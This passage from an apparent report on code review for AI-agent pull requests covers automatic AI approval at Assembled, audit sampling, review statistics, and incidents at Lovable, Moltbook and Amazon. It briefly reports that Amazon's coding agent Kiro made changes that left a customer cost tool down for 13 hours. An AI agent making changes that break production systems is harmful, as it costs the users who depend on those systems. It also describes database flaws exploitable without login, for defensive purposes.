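Someone also has to decide how to sort the PRs. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that changes to payments, authorisation, database structure and shared interfaces should go to an engineer who owns that area, regardless of who wrote the code. A tool can recognise many of these changes by checking the files they touch against a list. But an agent might put the invoice export in a new file in a folder called "reports", which the list would not cover. It is safer to have an AI reviewer assess the risk as well, and to send the PR to a person if it touches a listed file or the reviewer considers it risky. The agent that wrote the change should not take part in this decision.

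### Automatic approval at Assembled

*Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) describes such a system at Assembled, a software company where Wang is chief technology officer. After the company's engineers adopted coding agents, the median wait for a first review grew from 3.5 hours in December 2025 to over 16 hours in May 2026.

Two agents with models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, now review each PR separately. A third agent reads both reviews, applies the company's policy and decides whether to approve. To be approved by the agent, a PR needs a good description, fewer than 1,000 changed lines and direct evidence that it works, such as a screenshot. It also can't touch login, billing, permissions or secrets, or introduce a new architectural pattern.

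Assembled began with PRs that changed only tests. It then gave the full system to a small group of engineers, while the team in charge reviewed every PR and compared its decision with the system's. Under the first policy, the system rejected so many PRs that engineers were likely to stop using it, and the restrictions added little safety. The company relaxed them and expanded gradually, checking the quality of approvals daily at first and less often later.

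In the three weeks after the launch to the whole team, the system approved 43% of merged PRs. The number of merged PRs rose to 2.4 times its level before coding agents. Bug reports fell by 27%, and the share of PRs that were later reverted stayed at 0.8%. Each attempt cost about $3.57. The company also merged 3.5 times as many large PRs, although most still needed a human reviewer. Wang attributes this increase to reviewers being able to concentrate on large PRs once they no longer had to review the small ones.

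Wang warns that the period is too short to draw conclusions about bugs, and that the automatic reviewer may not have caused the whole change. A steady revert rate is weak evidence here too. Engineers began to shape their PRs to fit the policy, mostly by making smaller changes with better evidence. But people under pressure may also learn what the policy doesn't catch. Assembled therefore tracks who requests the most automatic approvals and talks to them about how they use the system.

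The published policy is mostly based on how much harm a bad change could do. A team that copies it should also exclude from AI approval any changes that can't be undone and changes to shared functions used in many places. The 1,000-line limit seems high, given that AI reviewers find fewer bugs in large changes.

Each automatically approved PR also needs a named person who is accountable for it. The LeadDev survey asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Kerner reports that 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it. With automatic approval, nobody has approved the individual PR, so a team should decide in advance who is accountable.

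### Auditing what the AI reviewer approved

In the same survey, 74% of respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This catches false alarms but not the flaws that the tool missed. To estimate how many it misses, a team can regularly give a random sample of automatically approved PRs a full human review. If the team instead picked PRs that looked suspicious, it would learn little about the rest. The reviewers should not see the AI's comments until they have finished.

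Suppose the shop has approved 1,000 PRs automatically. It audits 100 of them and finds a serious flaw in two. The estimate is 2%, or about 20 of the 1,000 PRs, though with so few audits the true share could be from about 0.2% to 7%. Auditors also miss flaws. If they find only half, the estimate doubles to 4%, or 40 PRs. The shop can plant flaws to measure how many the auditors miss.

At 20 minutes each, the 100 audits take about 33 hours, compared with 333 hours for reviewing all 1,000 PRs.

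If n audits find no flaws, the true share of flawed PRs could still be as high as about 3/n. After 100 clean audits, it could still be as high as 3%, which may be acceptable for help pages. For payments, a team might want no more than one serious flaw in 10,000 PRs, which would take about 30,000 clean audits to show. No ordinary team can do that many, which is another reason to keep people reviewing such changes.

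The estimate applies only to the reviewer the team audited. Yang, He and colleagues found that some newer models did better overall but, in up to 8.9% of cases, missed bugs that an older model had caught. A team should therefore audit more PRs for a while after it changes the model or the approval policy. If an audit finds a serious flaw, the team should recheck similar merged PRs. It should also send similar new PRs to a person until it understands why the AI reviewer missed the flaw.

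## What happens when review is skipped

Skipping review adds no flaws to a program, but more of the existing ones reach users. The earlier formula for released vulnerabilities also works for flaws of any kind, counted per change instead of per line:

released flaws = changes × flaws per change × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month, with an average of 0.2 flaws per change, and finds half of the flaws before release. It releases 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 flaws a month. With agents, the team makes 200 changes a month but finds only 30% of the flaws. It now releases 200 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 28 flaws a month, 2.8 times as many, even though the average number of flaws per change has not risen.

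Skipping review could plausibly lower the share of flaws found from 50% to 30%. In this illustration, tests find 30% of all flaws and reviewers find another 20% that the tests missed.

When the share of flaws caught before release falls by 20 percentage points, released flaws increase by a larger factor for a team that was catching most of them. A fall from 50% to 30% multiplies released flaws by 1.4, while a fall from 90% to 70% triples them.

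The formula treats all changes alike. A team that skips review only for the wording of help pages loses very little, so the share of unreviewed changes is a poor measure of the harm unless we also know which changes they are.

### How often agents' changes merge without review

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), an index of agent activity on GitHub, covers 230 agent PRs merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026. No person other than the PR's author reviewed 44.3% of them. In Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026), which covers 268 PRs from mid-July to mid-August, the share was 54.5%.

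Chance alone could move either figure by about six points in either direction, and both depend heavily on the mix of agents, so they don't necessarily show that people became less careful over the summer. In the later sample, about 20% of GitHub Copilot's PRs had no human reviewer, compared with 87% for ZCode, an agent that wasn't listed in the spring figures.

Other studies used different measures. Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, counted the people who handled each of 25,264 agent PRs from May to July 2025. The PRs came from 2,361 projects with at least 100 stars, which are bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like. *On Autopilot?* (2026) looked for outside comments on PRs that people had made with AI. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agents' PRs with people's in the same five projects.

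| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *Merged, Not Measured* | Agent PRs with no review or comment from another account | 11% |
| *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, February 2026 | Merged agent PRs that no person reviewed, not even the one who ran the agent | About 12% |
| Amplifying, spring 2026 | Merged agent PRs with no human reviewer except the author | 44.3% |
| *On Autopilot?* | Merged PRs by people using AI, with no outside review or comment | 79.0% |
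| Raida and Hou | Agent PRs that only one person handled | 88.7% |

Someone did review the code in the 88.7% of PRs that had no second person involved. In 78.9% of all PRs, one person both reviewed the agent's work and added code to it, and in another 9.8% one person reviewed it and changed nothing.

If an agent is only a tool, a PR checked only by the person who ran it has skipped review, because that person is checking their own work. If the agent counts as the author, that person is an independent reviewer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that in the average project, 34.5% of merged agent PRs had no human review and another 40.1% were examined only by the submitter. Together, about 75% were not reviewed by a second person, compared with 52% of human PRs.

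The 11% in the table is probably too low. One of the five projects, crewAI, posted AI agents' reviews from a maintainer's account, so they looked like a person's. For 162 of its 283 agent PRs, such a review was the only comment from anyone but the author.

### Why personal projects distort the counts

Someone who writes a hobby program alone has no colleague to review their code. When they merge an agent's PR themselves, it counts as unreviewed, even though they have always worked without a reviewer.

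A few such people can dominate the total. Suppose ten teams each merge ten agent PRs after careful review, while one hobbyist merges 100 unread. Half of the PRs are then unreviewed, even though ten of the eleven projects review everything. Real activity is about as lopsided. The median project in Raida and Hou's data had one or two agent PRs in three months, but projects with up to five contributors averaged 50.2, because a few of them used agents very heavily.

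Amplifying tries to avoid this by basing its main figure on projects that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars. In its summer data, people reviewed 70.7% of Cursor's PRs in these projects, but 40% across all projects. For Devin, the shares were 32% and 13.3%. Ten stars is a low bar, so the sample will still include some personal projects.

Public counts also leave out private company code, where a missed flaw may do more harm. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about a third of pull requests had no human review in April 2026, partly because the company had decided to exempt some.

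People also skip review more often for some types of agent change than for others. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that in projects that merged some PRs without review, nobody had reviewed 69% of the agents' changes to tests, 41% of their reorganisations of existing code, and 25% of their bug fixes. For human PRs, the unreviewed share hardly varied with the type of change. People seem to save their attention for the agent changes that look most dangerous. That is sensible, but leaving tests unreviewed is risky, because a bad test can let faulty code past everyone who relies on that test later.

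### Whether less review leads to more defects

The best evidence that thin review leads to defects comes from human-written code. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied three large open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. For each component, they compared the number of post-release defects with the share of changes reviewed (coverage) and with how actively reviewers took part (participation). They estimated that low coverage was associated with up to two additional defects per component, and low participation with up to five.

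The larger effect of participation suggests that a review without discussion may catch little. But the study is observational. A team in a hurry may both review less and write worse code, so rushing could explain some of the defects.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) similarly state in the abstract of *AI Code in the Wild* that when review is shallow, defects from AI last longer and spread to more files and projects. They ran a detector of AI-written code on changes to the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects from 2022 to mid-2025, and on more than 7,000 changes connected with known vulnerabilities. However, they give no figures for how long the defects lasted or how far they spread.

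The detector is also weak. It classified 71.8% of its test files correctly, including 72.2% of the AI-written ones. Half of the test files were human-written, so it must have mislabelled about 29% of those as AI. In real projects, the share of files it labelled as AI ranged from 25% for Java to 45% for TypeScript, so false alarms could account for much of what it found. It also attributed 60% to 68% of contributions from 2022 to AI, although AI coding tools were still new then.

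In the paper, vulnerabilities attributed to AI were about as severe as human ones, but attackers could reach 86.8% of them over a network, compared with 80.8% of human ones. This may be because people use AI more for web applications, which are already on a network. The comparison is worth following up with a better detector.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Rahman and Shihab that followed agents' code over time. People modified it less often than human-written code, but their changes more often corrected a mistake than adapted the code to a new need. People may modify agents' code less because it needs little upkeep, or because they avoid changing code they don't understand.

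In Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026), Raida said that projects merged 81.2% of agent PRs with one reviewer and 80.3% of those with several people involved. These similar rates don't show that one reviewer catches as much as several, because the data contained no reverts or later fixes.

Reasonable evidence links thin review to defects in human-written code, but hardly anyone has measured this for machine-written code. Individual failures can at least show what kinds of flaw get through and which checks would have found them.

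### The Lovable databases

Lovable is a service that uses AI to build web applications from descriptions in ordinary language. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) reports that Palmer and others discovered on 20 March 2025 that strangers could read and change the data in many of these applications.

A Lovable application typically runs in the user's browser and queries the database directly, with a key that anyone can find in the web page. This is safe as long as the database checks what each user may do, using row-level security rules such as "a customer may read only the rows with their own customer number". If that rule is missing, hiding other customers' data on the page doesn't protect it, because an attacker can bypass the page and query the database. The invoice export had the same kind of flaw, but in a Lovable application a single missing rule can expose a whole table.

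According to Palmer's technical summary, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), attackers didn't need to log in. *Lovable Vulnerability Explained*, an article by the software vendor Superblocks, reports that Palmer's scan found 303 unprotected endpoints in 170 projects. The exposed data included email addresses, phone numbers and payment status.

Two more numbers come only from social media posts on Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* page, so they are weak evidence. One post says Palmer's scan covered 1,645 applications, which would mean about 10% had the flaw. Another says a later scan of about 159,000 Lovable projects found 7,403 with tables of email addresses open to strangers, but that this isn't a confirmed rate of leaks. Neither post compares these applications with similar ones that people wrote.

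It isn't known how many owners reviewed their applications before publishing them, and Lovable disputes that checking was its job. *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, records the company's position that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. That leaves the last check to a customer who may have chosen Lovable because they can't program and may never have heard of row-level security.

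These accounts show that strangers could have taken the data, but not how much anyone took. With little effort, the owner could have run a useful check by asking someone to request another user's data without logging in.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became popular in early 2026. Its founder announced, "I didn't write a single line of code". *Hacking Moltbook*, by Wiz, which sells cloud security, describes how the company's researchers got into the database within minutes of starting to browse the site.

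The researchers found the database key in the page's code, where anyone could see it, and used it to request three rows from the table of agents. Row-level security would have made the database return nothing or an error, but Moltbook had none, so the reply contained the secret tokens that let those agents log in. The researchers could access 1.5 million such tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys for other services. They could also edit anyone's posts.

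Wiz contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January, and the team closed the last known security hole just over three hours later, after four rounds of fixes. The first round protected the most sensitive tables, but strangers could still edit posts. Wiz later found another exposed table with more than 29,000 email addresses. Checking only the table in the original complaint would have missed the other problems.

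Wiz traces the problem to a single database setting and doesn't say whether anyone had reviewed the site before launch. Sending one request without logging in would have revealed the flaw, but reading the program might not have, because the missing rule belonged in the database's settings.

Wiz deleted the data it had accessed and reports no theft by others. But security researcher Jameson O'Reilly independently found the same hole, so it was evidently not hard to find.

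### Amazon's outages

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that four serious incidents hit Amazon's shopping website in one week in March 2026. During one of them, customers couldn't check out for six hours. The incidents were outages rather than data thefts, and it is disputed whether machine-written code played any part.

Roytburg writes that, according to the Financial Times, an internal Amazon document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the phrase before a meeting about them. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames its own systems for letting the mistake spread further than it should have.

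The press report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* attributes the rule about senior approval, which Amazon denies, to a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president.

Amazon does seem to have tightened its checks in other ways. Roytburg cites a CNBC report that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers need two reviews before they change any of 335 critical systems. As NDTV describes it, this rule depends on how important the system is, so nobody has to decide which changes count as AI-assisted.

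It is unclear from these accounts whether anyone reviewed the changes that caused the outages. Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it has a reason to play down their role. The first version of the internal document points to a larger role than Amazon admits, and NDTV links one of the outages to Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q. But neither source establishes whether AI wrote any of the faulty code, so the case is poor evidence about skipping review of machine-written code. If Amazon's account is right, the case does show a risk that code review can miss, because an engineer who acts on an AI tool's bad advice may never submit a pull request.

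The same press report describes a more direct case at Amazon's cloud division. In December 2025, engineers let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes, and a tool that customers use to calculate their costs was down for 13 hours.

### Why an open flaw costs more now

Attackers' limited time used to give little-known applications with security holes some protection, but that protection is shrinking. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combine widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Organisations in several sectors have reported incidents.

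The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploit are new. AI has made it easier to look for familiar mistakes in many places and to keep trying. Missing permission checks are easy to find this way, because a program can send the same request to thousands of websites and check which ones respond.

If attackers have a 1% chance each month of finding a particular flaw, the chance that they find it within a year is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. If the monthly chance rises to 5%, the yearly chance rises to 46%, and the expected loss from releasing the same flaw is about four times as high. The NCSC hasn't published such probabilities, so these are only examples.

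The evidence for the rise is recent. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts hadn't yet seen exploitation grow in line with the number of vulnerabilities people were finding. The NCSC's statement also covers all software, not just machine-written code.

AI also helps defenders. In the same article, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne points out that Linux developers fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. But fixes help only if somebody maintains the software. If an agent built an application over a weekend and its owner has since moved on, nobody is there to install them.

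### When skipping review does little harm

The Lovable and Moltbook cases are known because something went wrong. Applications that were released without review and caused no trouble don't get written up, so these cases can't show how often skipping review leads to harm.

Some evidence suggests that the harm is limited, or at least slow to appear. Revert rates stayed flat at the company in He and colleagues' study, although hidden flaws could still surface later. Merging agents' work without review has also become less common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that 34% of projects with agent PRs merged all of them without review in May 2025, but only 13% did in February 2026.

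Agent PRs sometimes get at least as much attention as human ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that PRs from four of the five agents drew more comments on average than human PRs, although projects merged them faster. In the five projects in *Merged, Not Measured*, people merged only 12% of the agent PRs that nobody else had approved, compared with 61% of such human PRs.

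This caution can also delay acceptable changes. In one of these projects, Devin proposed deleting two lines that, according to its description, duplicated some data. Four weeks later, a developer submitted the same deletion, and a colleague approved it within seven minutes.

For software whose failure harms nobody, skipping review can be the right decision. Review saves time overall if

f × q × C > m,

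where f is the number of flaws per change, q the additional share of flaws that review catches, C the cost of a released flaw in minutes of work, and m the length of the review in minutes. The team at the start of this section had 0.2 flaws per change, and review raised its detection rate by 20 percentage points. A 20-minute review then pays off only if a released flaw costs more than 20 / (0.2 × 0.2) = 500 minutes on average, or a little over eight hours.

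Reviewing every change to a script that sorts logs for one person would waste time, because a mistake would make that person lose only a few minutes. The same is true of a prototype that its author will soon delete, as long as it holds no real data or passwords.

The average time lost per flaw can be misleading when a few flaws take far longer to deal with than the rest. Suppose 99 flaws out of 100 take an hour each and the last one takes 1,000 hours. The average is about 11 hours, so review is worth it, even though nearly every flaw it catches would have taken only an hour. A team that judges from recent experience may well conclude that review is pointless and stop just before the 1,000-hour flaw appears.

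The harm a bug can cause can change even when the code doesn't. Someone who builds a to-do list for personal use can reasonably skip reviewing the code. If they later let other people create accounts, a missing permission check that was harmless before now exposes every user's data. Because the code hasn't changed, there is no pull request to prompt them to look for the problem.
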